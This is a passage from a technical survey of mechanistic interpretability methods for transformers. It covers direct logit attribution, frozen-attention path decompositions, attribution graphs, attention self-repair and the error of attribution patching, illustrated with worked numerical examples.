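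Even a perfect filter would leave many weights to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would require about 45 million. Turner and colleagues think a better way of splitting up the model is more promising than a better measure of importance.

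Both measures test one weight at a time, so they can underestimate weights that support the same token. In the example with invented numbers, removing one path's push of 3 on "E" lowers its probability from 95% to 48% and raises the loss by 0.69. Three such increases sum to 2.07, but removing all three pushes raises the loss by 6.05, because "E" then falls far behind the competing tokens. The loss after pruning includes such joint effects, so they must be small for the least effective 70% of weights. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even with a sparse set of helpful weights, competition through the softmax and the interaction of several paths would still need explaining.

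They also say that the two measures don't scale easily to the largest models, except perhaps for weights that act directly on logits. Even in their tiny model, finding the sign of a weight's average helpfulness took about a billion tokens of text, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

### Additive factual recall

In larger models, too, several contributions can add up to an answer that none of them would produce alone. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif. In it, several components independently raise the correct token's logit, they differ in which other tokens they raise, and their contributions add up on the correct answer. They illustrate it with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 favors "false". The number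 8 gets a logit difference of −0.5, or a 38% probability of "true", while 12 gets +0.5, or 62%. If every value were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 0.7% and 99.3%. Each part can therefore somewhat favor wrong answers with little effect on the output probabilities, as long as the gap between the total logits is large.

"Summing Up the Facts" tests whether factual recall works this way on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "is in the country of" and "plays the sport of". For each prompt, it lists other facts about the subject and other possible answers. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia-2.8b ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Rome is related to the Colosseum and Albania is a country, but only Italy is both. Subject heads raise the logits of facts about the subject even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. For example, some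 raise the logit of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

The team then removed each group of components from the final sum, without letting later components react, and reported the average loss on the correct answer. Converted into probabilities (e to the power of minus the average loss), some of their results are:

| Relation | Full model | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
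|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 51% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| is in the country of | 60% | 17% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 20% | 1% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

For the country prompts, the four drops in probability sum to 191 percentage points, but the full model gives the answer only 60%, so the drops can't be shares of the probability in the way that each group's contribution is a share of the logit. Removing a group tests whether the model needs it, and most groups are necessary for most relations. Subject heads matter little for sports, probably because the mixed heads also supply information about the athlete.

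Relation heads raise the logit of Italy about as much as those of other countries, so they contribute little to the logit difference between Italy and France. Without them, however, the probability of the right country falls from 60% to 2%, presumably because the logits of all countries fall relative to the rest of the vocabulary. A researcher who compares the right country only with other countries would therefore underestimate the effect of these heads. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of the work on indirect object identification (IOI), which explained how GPT-2 small selects the right name but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

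The team used few prompts, and the answers were mostly common words such as names of sports and countries. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens. The components' roles are less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, where relation heads often favor the correct answer itself. This preference disappeared in one such head when the team blocked attention from the relation's words to the subject, so information about the subject had reached the head through those words.

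Some components raise an answer's probability by lowering the logits of its rivals. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers, which the model lists one after another. Attention raises all the answers, including those already given, which the model then has to suppress to avoid repeating them. Most heads help both to raise and to suppress answers. Direct logit attribution for the next answer gives no credit to a component that only lowers an earlier one, although this raises the next answer's probability. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which passes credit for a logit back through the layers, acknowledges that it misses suppressive mechanisms because it stops at the logit. It suggests temperature scaling or a different target as possible remedies.

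## Path decompositions that freeze attention patterns and normalization

Direct logit attribution credits each contribution to a logit only to the last component that wrote it, but researchers can trace the contribution further back by freezing more of the model. In a transformer without MLP layers, only the normalization divisors and the attention patterns make the computation nonlinear. Holding both at their values on one prompt makes every head a fixed linear map. Each logit is then a sum of contributions from all the paths from the input tokens to the unembedding.

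### A path through two heads

Take a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. Let x(j) be the embedding at position j. The first-layer head has attention weights A₁(i, j) from position i to position j. Its matrix M₁, the product of its output and value matrices, determines what it writes when it attends to something. The second-layer head has A₂ and M₂. Normalization can stay out of the formulas, because a frozen divisor only multiplies a term by a known number. At position j, the second-layer head reads the stream

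y(j) = x(j) + Σₖ A₁(j, k) M₁ x(k)

Adding this head's output to the stream and multiplying everything out gives the final stream at position i:

r(i) = x(i) + Σⱼ A₁(i, j) M₁ x(j) + Σⱼ A₂(i, j) M₂ x(j) + Σⱼ Σₖ A₂(i, j) A₁(j, k) M₂ M₁ x(k)

A token's logit therefore has one part for the direct path from the current token, one for each head alone, and one for the path through both heads. Elhage and colleagues call the combined heads in the last part a virtual attention head, since the combination has its own pattern, A₂A₁, and its own matrix, M₂M₁. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already provide that two-token attention.

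The weights in A₂ look like constants here, but the model computes them from the stream:

A₂(i, j) = softmax over j of y(i) · B y(j)

where the matrix B combines the head's query and key matrices. The first-layer head contributes to y, so it influences where the second-layer head attends. It can therefore change the size of the term Σⱼ A₂(i, j) M₂ x(j), in which neither A₁ nor M₁ appears.

Suppose the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and the model should predict "Sally". The first-layer head marks each token with the token before it, so "Sally" is marked "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", the second-layer head, an induction head, attends to the token with the matching mark and copies it. Suppose this head can attend only to "Sally" and the first position in the text, where its score is always 2 and it copies nothing useful. "Sally" has a score of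 4, all of it due to the mark, so the softmax puts 88% of the attention on "Sally". If full attention would add 10 to the logit of "Sally", the head adds 8.8.

The path decomposition attributes all 8.8 to the second-layer head alone and none to the first-layer head, provided that copying the first-layer head's mark doesn't directly affect the logit. But without the first-layer head, the score of "Sally" would be 0, its share of the attention would be 12%, and its logit would be 1.2.

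### Loss by path length

Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length contribute to a model's predictions. They first ran the model and saved every attention pattern. In a second run, they fixed the heads to these patterns and recorded each head's output, but added zeros to the residual stream instead. The prediction then depends only on the current token, so the loss of this run measures the direct path. In each later run, they kept the saved patterns and recorded the heads' outputs again, but added the outputs recorded in the previous run. The third run therefore includes paths through one head, because the heads in the second run could read only embeddings. The fourth also includes paths through two heads, which covers every path in a two-layer model and restores the original loss. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution of the paths added.

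Elhage and colleagues found that, in their two-layer attention-only model, the paths through two heads, called virtual heads, lowered the loss only a little once the shorter paths were included. They concluded that the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer, were the parts to study. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, since the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers.

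All of these runs use patterns saved from the intact model, so the procedure credits single-head paths with the effects of patterns that two heads produced together. In the "Sally" example, it would credit them with the full 8.8. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this limit and distinguish composition through values, where one head copies what another wrote, from composition through keys and queries, where one head affects where another attends. The procedure measures only composition through values, but the induction heads in the same model depend on composition through keys. A software bug also made them underestimate composition in one diagram. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

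### Attribution graphs

Freezing attention patterns and normalization divisors does not make a model with MLP layers linear, because the neurons' activation function is also nonlinear. Common activation functions multiply a neuron's input by a gate that depends on that input. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) holds this gate constant in a small transformer trained on Othello. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) replaces the MLPs with transcoders, whose features read from and write to the residual stream linearly, so it does not need to approximate any nonlinear function for a given input.

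Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of all later MLP layers. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same about 50% of the time, on text where the original model had been right but not very confident.

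Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original model's run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder misses part of an MLP's output. The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit on that prompt exactly. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, below which it outputs zero.

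An attribution graph describes this model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge between two features is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

edge from s to t = activation of s × sum over paths from s to t

A path from s to t passes through attention heads and residual connections, and each head on it contributes its frozen attention weight times its matrix M, as in the two-head formula. The edges into a feature sum to its input, apart from any bias. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses roughly 20% of the behavior explained.

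The exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because each error term is defined as the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. A transcoder with random features would match just as well, with larger errors. A better test is how much of the explanation runs through features instead of error terms, which have no inputs and can't be traced back. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in garbled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

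### Perturbing features in the real model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. They set the MLP outputs over a range of layers to values that include the change, then ran the rest of the model with those values. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the last digit was wrong but the approximate size was still right. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 changed the answer to 91.

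They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compare the effect on later features with the graph's prediction | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Ablate every feature on 20 prompts and compare the change in the output distribution with the feature's total influence in the graph | Influence predicted the change better than direct edges or the feature's activation did |
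| Make the same change in the original and the local replacement model, and compare their activations one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalized squared error of about 0.4 |

A rank correlation of 0.72 is good support for using the graphs to find important features, but this test compared absolute sizes, so it doesn't show whether the graphs get the sign right. In the last test, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true change would have an error of at least 0.36 even if its length were ideal, so most of the error one layer after the change seems to be in the direction. The errors compound over further layers, and the predicted size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size, since the original model divides a longer residual stream by a larger number.

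Ameisen and colleagues also kept the original model's attention patterns frozen during their interventions, so the tests check the transcoder and the frozen denominators but not the assumption that attention patterns stay the same. Freezing the patterns also nearly guarantees that a direct edge will pass, because the edge is a fixed linear effect in both models. The tests are informative mainly about whether the effects carry on correctly through further features. In the case studies, they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and they often had to reverse a feature's activation because setting it to zero changed the output too little.

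### Other inputs

If the first "Aunt" in the example prompt becomes "Uncle", "Sally" carries the wrong mark, so the real second-layer head puts only 12% of its attention there, for a logit of 1.2. The frozen model keeps the 88% and still predicts 8.8. It was exactly right on the original prompt because the 88% was copied from that run, but that number doesn't show how the head would respond to another word.

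Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and diverges further away. This comparison overstates how accurate a model with frozen patterns is near that point. A first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope there, whereas freezing removes the part of the slope that runs through the patterns. If the mark on "Sally" gets 10% weaker, the score falls from 4 to 3.6, the attention falls to 83%, and the logit falls by about 0.5, but the frozen model predicts no change. Freezing the divisor also removes part of the slope, which is why the linear account gives an entropy neuron almost no effect.

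Another input may also activate features that were inactive on the first prompt and are therefore missing from that prompt's graph. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit in which features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, and a graph built on a familiar name leaves out the suppressed features by default. Goodfire, an interpretability company, criticizes methods that decompose activations more broadly for making it hard to predict how a model will behave on a distribution other than the one studied.

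### Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has strong edges from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. They write that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

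Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. An attention score before the softmax multiplies the stream at the query position by the stream at the key position. If each stream is a sum of features with activations a and directions d, the score is a sum over pairs:

score(i, j) = Σ over features f at i and g at j of a(f) a(g) × (d(f) · B d(g))

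plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. In the invented example, the whole score of 4 for "Sally" comes from the pair of "Aunt" on the query side and the mark "Aunt" on the key side, which is the influence that the frozen decomposition missed. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. Tracing every route through many layers would take too long, so they decompose the stream into features at every layer. The cost is that attribution through the MLPs is no longer linear.

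In the real model, the relevant heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from "Sally", but only where a chosen 3% to 10% of heads compute their keys. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. With the patterns of all other heads frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, so some of the other heads probably compensate by attending to "Sally" when the chosen ones stop. Freezing therefore changes how many heads the behavior appears to depend on.

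For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, and moving these features to another option changed the answer. Error terms obscured how the model computed the features.

The clearest case is a prompt asking whether a banana is yellow, which the model answers with "Yes" (or "No" if the prompt has red instead). In both graphs, similar features on the word "banana" contributed to the answer, but through different heads. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the color matched, and another when it didn't. A graph that sums over all heads loses this distinction. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

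These attributions explain scores, but the head's output depends on attention weights. If the resting position in the invented example had a score of 6 instead of 2, "Sally" would still have a score of 4 and the same explanation, but would get only 12% of the attention. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. They also leave out the effect of token positions.

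The number of pairs is another obstacle. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses 24,576 features on each side, or about 600 million pairs. It considers only 10,000 candidates for each output feature, starting from the 100 key features that contribute most to what the head writes. That could miss a key feature that attracts attention without contributing to the output, as the mark on "Sally" does. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such features without training an autoencoder.

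Many newer graphs still leave attention patterns unexplained. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) use the same open-source library to calculate edges, treating attention, normalization and MLP nonlinearities as constants.

### Credit through keys, queries and values

*Every Component Is a Lookup*, published in May 2026, uses the model's own heads and MLPs instead of trained features. Its method, UNPACK, treats both as lookups. In an MLP, a neuron's input weights act as the key and its output weights as the value, which the neuron writes if it activates. UNPACK needs a single run of the model. It starts from direct logit attribution and splits each component's credit among the positions or neurons that supplied its output. It then passes each share to the earlier components that produced the matching score,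 and repeats this until all credit reaches the input tokens.

For attention heads, credit can pass through the keys alone or through the keys, queries and values together. On 100 indirect object identification prompts in GPT-2 small, using the best-performing setup, the correct name received the most credit of any token on 97% of prompts when credit passed through all three inputs, and on 21% when it passed only through the keys. Wang and colleagues had found that certain heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name by changing the name movers' queries. These heads get no credit for this effect when attention patterns are frozen, but UNPACK ranked them first by median rank among the attention heads feeding those queries.

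The method also separates copying from suppression. The second mention of the repeated name received 7.3% of the total positive credit for predicting that name, while the first mention received 22.2%. In control prompts with three different names, the name corresponding to the second mention received 23.9%. Although both mentions are the same word, only the second triggers the model's suppression of it. In five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention always received much less credit than the first.

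These results are encouraging, but the task's circuit was already known, and the researchers chose their preferred setup after comparing six on that task. The setup divides credit equally between keys, queries and values, a convention that the algebra doesn't require. Knockout experiments on the Pythia models support using the scores for individual connections to predict causal effects. The full paths, however, describe only what the model computed on the original prompt, not what it would compute after a change, so the researchers present them as a complement to interventions.

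## Attention scores whose removal changes little

Texts often repeat names, so an attention head can attend to the same answer at several positions. Suppose the prompt in the "Aunt Sally" example mentions Aunt Sally twice before the final "Aunt". Each mention of "Sally" carries the mark "Aunt" and has an attention score of 4, and the first position in the text still has a score of 2. After the softmax, each "Sally" has an attention weight of 47%, and the head adds 9.4 to the logit of "Sally".

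Because the weights must sum to one, lowering one score raises the weights of all other positions. Deleting a mark lowers the score of that mention from 4 to 0:

| Marks deleted | Attention on the two mentions | Attention on the first position | Logit of "Sally" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% and 47% | 6% | 9.4 | |
| One | 2% and 87% | 12% | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| Both | 11% and 11% | 79% | 2.1 | 7.2 |

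Deleting each mark alone causes losses that sum to 1.1, while deleting both together causes a loss of 7.2. A researcher who patches one position at a time would wrongly conclude that the marks hardly matter.

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) calls this effect attention self-repair. In its example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing either of the first two scores alone moves its weight to the other position, and the output stays at 1. Removing both moves all the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

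Rushing and Nanda describe other forms of self-repair, in which the final normalization or a sparse set of neurons compensates for a missing head. Here the compensation happens inside the head, before it writes to the residual stream, rather than in later components.

### Deleting a weight or removing a score

Direct logit attribution keeps the attention pattern fixed, so it assigns 0.5 to each of the first two positions in this example. The matching intervention deletes one weight without changing the others, which lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. Removing a score also rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

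Let μ be the total weight on the removed positions, o(D) the weighted average of their values, and o(S) the weighted average of the values that remain. The output falls by

μ · o(D) if the other weights stay the same

μ · (o(D) − o(S)) if they are rescaled

*Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026), a paper on models that restrict some attention to nearby tokens, derives the second formula. It also gives an upper limit on the change, 2μ times the length of the longest value vector, so removing positions with little weight always causes only a small change. In the example from Edin and colleagues, removing one score gives μ = 0.5 and the two averages are equal, so the change is zero.

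In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept only the N tokens with the highest attention weights at every head, layer and position, and looked for the smallest N that left the model's loss close to normal. When the kept weights were left unchanged, this N varied widely across nine language models. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to one could reduce it substantially.

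If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens with identical values, keeping ten tokens at their original weights preserves 1% of the output. With rescaling, a single token preserves all of it. Without rescaling, the head would seem to need nearly all the tokens, although they all supply the same information. Mudarisov and colleagues use models with identical values to show that the number of tokens that seem necessary can grow with the length of the text even when there is nothing new to retrieve.

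### The gradient of an attention score

Redistribution also affects the gradients used in attribution patching. Let a(j) be the attention score of position j, s(j) its weight and z the logit of interest. Let g(j) be the gradient of z with respect to s(j), with the other weights held fixed. It equals the dot product of the value vector v(j) and the gradient of z with respect to the head's output.

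Raising a(j) by a tiny amount ε raises s(j) by ε · s(j)(1 − s(j)) and lowers every other weight s(k) by ε · s(j)s(k). Adding up the effects on the logit gives

∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) × [(1 − s(j)) g(j) − Σ s(k)g(k)], summing over all k other than j

The other weights sum to 1 − s(j), so this simplifies to

∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) × Σₖ s(k) (g(j) − g(k))

A score therefore matters to the extent that its position is more or less useful than the average of what the head already reads. The rule for small pushes on competing tokens has the same form.

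This gradient vanishes if all positions with substantial weight have the same g, because every difference in the sum is then zero or has almost no weight. Edin and colleagues prove that this happens under the conditions for attention self-repair. The gradient also vanishes if s(j) is close to 1, because the weights of all other positions are then close to zero.

In the example with two mentions of "Sally", g is 10 for each mention and 0 for the first position. The gradient for each mention's score is 0.47 × 0.06 × 10, or about 0.30. Deleting both marks changes each score by 4, so the estimated loss is 2 × 4 × 0.30 = 2.4, a third of the true 7.2. The estimate also understates the effect of the first-layer head that wrote both marks, because that head acts through these scores.

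Now suppose the prompt mentions Sally only once, and the score on "Sally" is 10 instead of 4. The weight on "Sally" is 99.97%, and the gradient is only 0.003. The gradient gives an estimated loss of 0.03 for lowering the score to 0, but the true loss is 8.8. Removing this one score would reveal its importance, which the gradient misses. If two positions supply the same information, removing one score at a time also misses their importance. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that gradients overlook many important queries and keys because the attention weights are saturated in this way.

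Attention weights close to 1 can arise even in very small models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained one-layer, single-head models on a task built around a trigger token. At every position other than the trigger, the head put nearly all its attention on the first position. The gradient for that position's score is then almost zero, although removing the score would move all of that attention to other positions. The paper attributes this concentration to the normalization in softmax. Models with ReLU attention reached comparable accuracy without it.

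The problem was known in general terms before Edin and colleagues described the role of similar values. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradients explain transformers unreliably. They froze the attention weights, so the attention scores got no credit.

### How often attention repairs itself

To find out how common the effect is, Edin and colleagues searched instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families for attention patterns that meet its conditions. They used tasks such as checking claims against a document, answering questions about a passage and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Each instance is the pattern of one head at one position, and it had to pass three tests:

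- The pattern includes at least one weight whose importance, s(j) × g(j), is in the top 1% for that input.
- At least two positions have weights above 0.01.
- Among those positions, the standard deviation of g is less than a tenth of its mean.

They found an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. Inputs from the fact-checking dataset FEVER average 336 tokens, and Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, which makes about 172,000 patterns per input. Even 1,200 instances would be less than 1% of these. But the first test keeps only patterns with a large influence on the answer, so these instances matter more than their share of all patterns suggests.

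The team then removed a pattern's two largest scores one at a time, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of removing both at once. In Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, removing both at once consistently had the larger effect. Results for the other models were similar. The team also repeated the comparison with three scores, and with limits of 0.05 and 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the third test. The looser limit added patterns with weaker self-repair, but the overall finding stayed the same.

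In the patterns that pass the third test, this gap follows largely from algebra. If the positions with substantial weight have nearly the same g, removing one of them can't change much. The number of such patterns is therefore more informative than the gap. But the gap also appeared in the first version of the paper, from May 2025, which selected patterns where several positions contributed substantially to the logit, without requiring their g to agree.

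The measured effects are also estimates. After removing a score, Edin and colleagues recomputed the softmax and recorded the change in the sum of s(k)g(k). They kept every g at its original value so that later components could not compensate as well. This calculation treats everything after the head as linear, so the effect on the real model's output could be larger or smaller.

### A flatter softmax in the backward pass

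The remedy in *GIM* changes only how the gradient passes back through the softmax, so the model's predictions stay the same. In the backward pass, the method divides all attention scores by a temperature T of 2, recomputes the softmax and uses the resulting weights in the gradient. The higher temperature makes the weights more even, so positions that had little weight get more. If their values differ from the others, the differences in the formula no longer cancel.

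With two mentions of "Sally", a temperature of 2 changes the weights from 47%, 47% and 6% to 42%, 42% and 16%. Putting these weights into the formula raises the gradient for each mention from 0.30 to 0.66. The estimated losses are then:

| Marks deleted | True loss | Estimate from the ordinary gradient | Estimate at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both | 7.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

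The higher temperature gives a better estimate for deleting both marks and a worse one for deleting a single mark. The method assumes that scores which can replace each other change together, which Edin and colleagues discuss as a limitation. This assumption is reasonable when estimating the effect of removing the first-layer head, which deletes both marks, but wrong when estimating the effect of removing one mention of "Sally", because the other mention remains.

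Edin and colleagues defend the extra credit with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers each fire a fatal shot at a prisoner at the same moment, both are responsible, although removing one bullet would not have saved him. They would give no credit to a part that contributes only after another is removed. Similarly, if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, the cancer still did not cause his actual death. The higher temperature follows this distinction only roughly, because it also raises the weight of positions that had almost none in the original run, and these may then receive credit too.

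There is also no single correct temperature. In the example, very high temperatures push all three weights toward a third, and the estimate for deleting both marks rises to 8.9, which is too high. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on results for Gemma-2 2B on two datasets. They later found that the best value differed between models and datasets and that very high values worked worse.

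The complete method, which also includes frozen normalization divisors and a correction for products, usually beat other gradient methods in Edin and colleagues' tests, but that is limited evidence that the improvement comes from undoing self-repair. They acknowledge that they can't establish this, because a higher temperature changes the gradients in several ways. Adding the temperature change alone to a standard gradient method gave inconsistent results, and sometimes made explanations worse in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models.

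### Counting a product twice

Gradients underestimate a component's effect when values are redundant, but they can also overestimate it when values are multiplied together. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both can depend on the same earlier activation X. In an example from Edin and colleagues, setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but the first-order estimate of the drop is 360.

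These figures arise, for instance, if X is 6, the query is 5X and the key is X. The score is then 30 × 6 = 180, or 5X². Its derivative is 10X, or 60, and multiplying by the change of 6 gives 360. This estimate is the sum of the effect of removing X from the query alone (180) and the effect of removing it from the key alone (180). Each effect is correct on its own, because the score is zero if either factor is zero. But once the query is zero, removing X from the key doesn't reduce the score any further.

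To correct this, *GIM* uses a rule that Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues introduced in *AttnLRP* (2024) for distributing an output score over the prompt tokens. If an operation multiplies N variables, the rule divides the gradient by N. Each factor in a product of two therefore gets half of the credit, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states. *GIM* applies the rule to the products of query and key, attention weight and value, and the two factors of a gated MLP.

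The rule has a justification in Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order of removal. If the query goes first, it accounts for the whole 180 and the key for nothing. If the key goes first, the shares are reversed. The average is 90 each, and the two sum to the true change. But this holds for removing the query and the key, and the rule applies the same factor of one half however much each of them depends on X:

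| Query | Key | True change | First-order estimate | Estimate after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5X | X | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 5X | 3 + X/2 | 180 | 270 | 135 |
| 5X | 6 | 180 | 180 | 90 |

In every row, X is 6, the score is 180, and setting X to zero reduces the score to 0. Halving the gradient gives the exact answer when the query and the key both depend entirely on X. When only the query depends on X, the ordinary gradient is already right, and halving it gives half the true value. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this and call the rule too coarse.

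Repeated halving also makes the credits depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the product by 24.

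One test compared two small image classifiers that used attention without a softmax. The models had the same weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. AttnLRP's pixel credits for the two models had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither set matched the effects of removing pixels one at a time, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this reordering, so the test shows only that AttnLRP's equal splitting of credit between multiplied factors is partly a convention.

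In BERT, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the method of Ali and colleagues, which passes credit only through the values. On short film reviews, the values-only method had a correlation of 0.52 with the effects of removing words one at a time, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. You and colleagues conclude that passing credit back through the softmax is a major source of error. However, they removed each word by masking it in the attention layers, which shifts its attention weight to the remaining words. If a review makes the same point twice, masking one mention may change little, so the measured effects also underestimate words that can replace each other.

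## Measured error of attribution patching

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a single gradient. The estimates can be wrong wherever the model isn't linear, for example at a saturated attention weight. Since 2023, several groups have measured how far the estimates are from the exact effects.

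### The estimate and its error

Let a be the activation of one component on the first prompt, and let M(a) be the output score, such as a logit difference, as a function of that activation alone. Patching replaces a with a + δ, where δ is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. The true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching assumes that M keeps changing at the rate it has at a. With ∇M(a) as the gradient, this gives

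estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which continues

Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, and δᵀHδ measures how sharply the score bends in the direction of the patch. The error is therefore half of this curvature plus the remainder. Doubling the patch doubles the estimate but quadruples the curvature term, so the estimate should be most reliable for small patches.

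In the toy model, the gradient of X's logit at the full stream (3, 4) is (1.28, −0.96). Removing component A is a patch with δ = (−2, 0), for which the estimate is −2.56. The other removals work the same way:

| Removed component | True change in X's logit | Estimate | Half the curvature | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.57 | −2.56 | −0.92 | −0.09 |
| B | −1.53 | −1.28 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
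| N | +4.00 | +3.84 | +1.77 | −1.61 |

Direct logit attribution overestimates the effect of removing A (4 instead of 3.57), while attribution patching underestimates it. Attribution patching also detects N, which direct logit attribution scores as zero, because the gradient passes through the normalization. N's error is only 0.16 partly by luck, because the curvature and the remainder are both large and nearly cancel.

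The technique goes back to Nanda's 2023 blog post *Attribution Patching*. It runs the model once on each prompt to record the activations, then makes one backward pass to get the gradient for every activation. Each patch then takes only a few multiplications. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, Nanda estimated that the GPT-2 XL example took about 30,000 times less compute than running every patch separately. He adds that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads.

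### What Nanda expected to go wrong

Nanda compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patches on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of most layers. They agreed poorly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. He suspects that this layer mostly extends the token embedding, which can take only about 50,000 values, so there is little reason to expect it to vary smoothly.

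Nanda counted five sources of nonlinearity: the softmax over attention scores, the neurons' activation functions, the product of attention weights and values, the division in layer normalization, and the output softmax. Each is nearly linear for small changes. The estimate is too small when a patch moves one of them out of a saturated region, such as an attention weight close to 0 or 1, because the gradient there is almost zero. It is too large when a patch moves one into saturation. Nanda worried less about overestimates. If a researcher checks the top candidates with exact patches, an overestimate leads to one unnecessary run, but nobody will check a component whose estimate is near zero.

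When Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching, saturated attention weights hid important components, but the method still clearly outperformed the other fast methods they studied.

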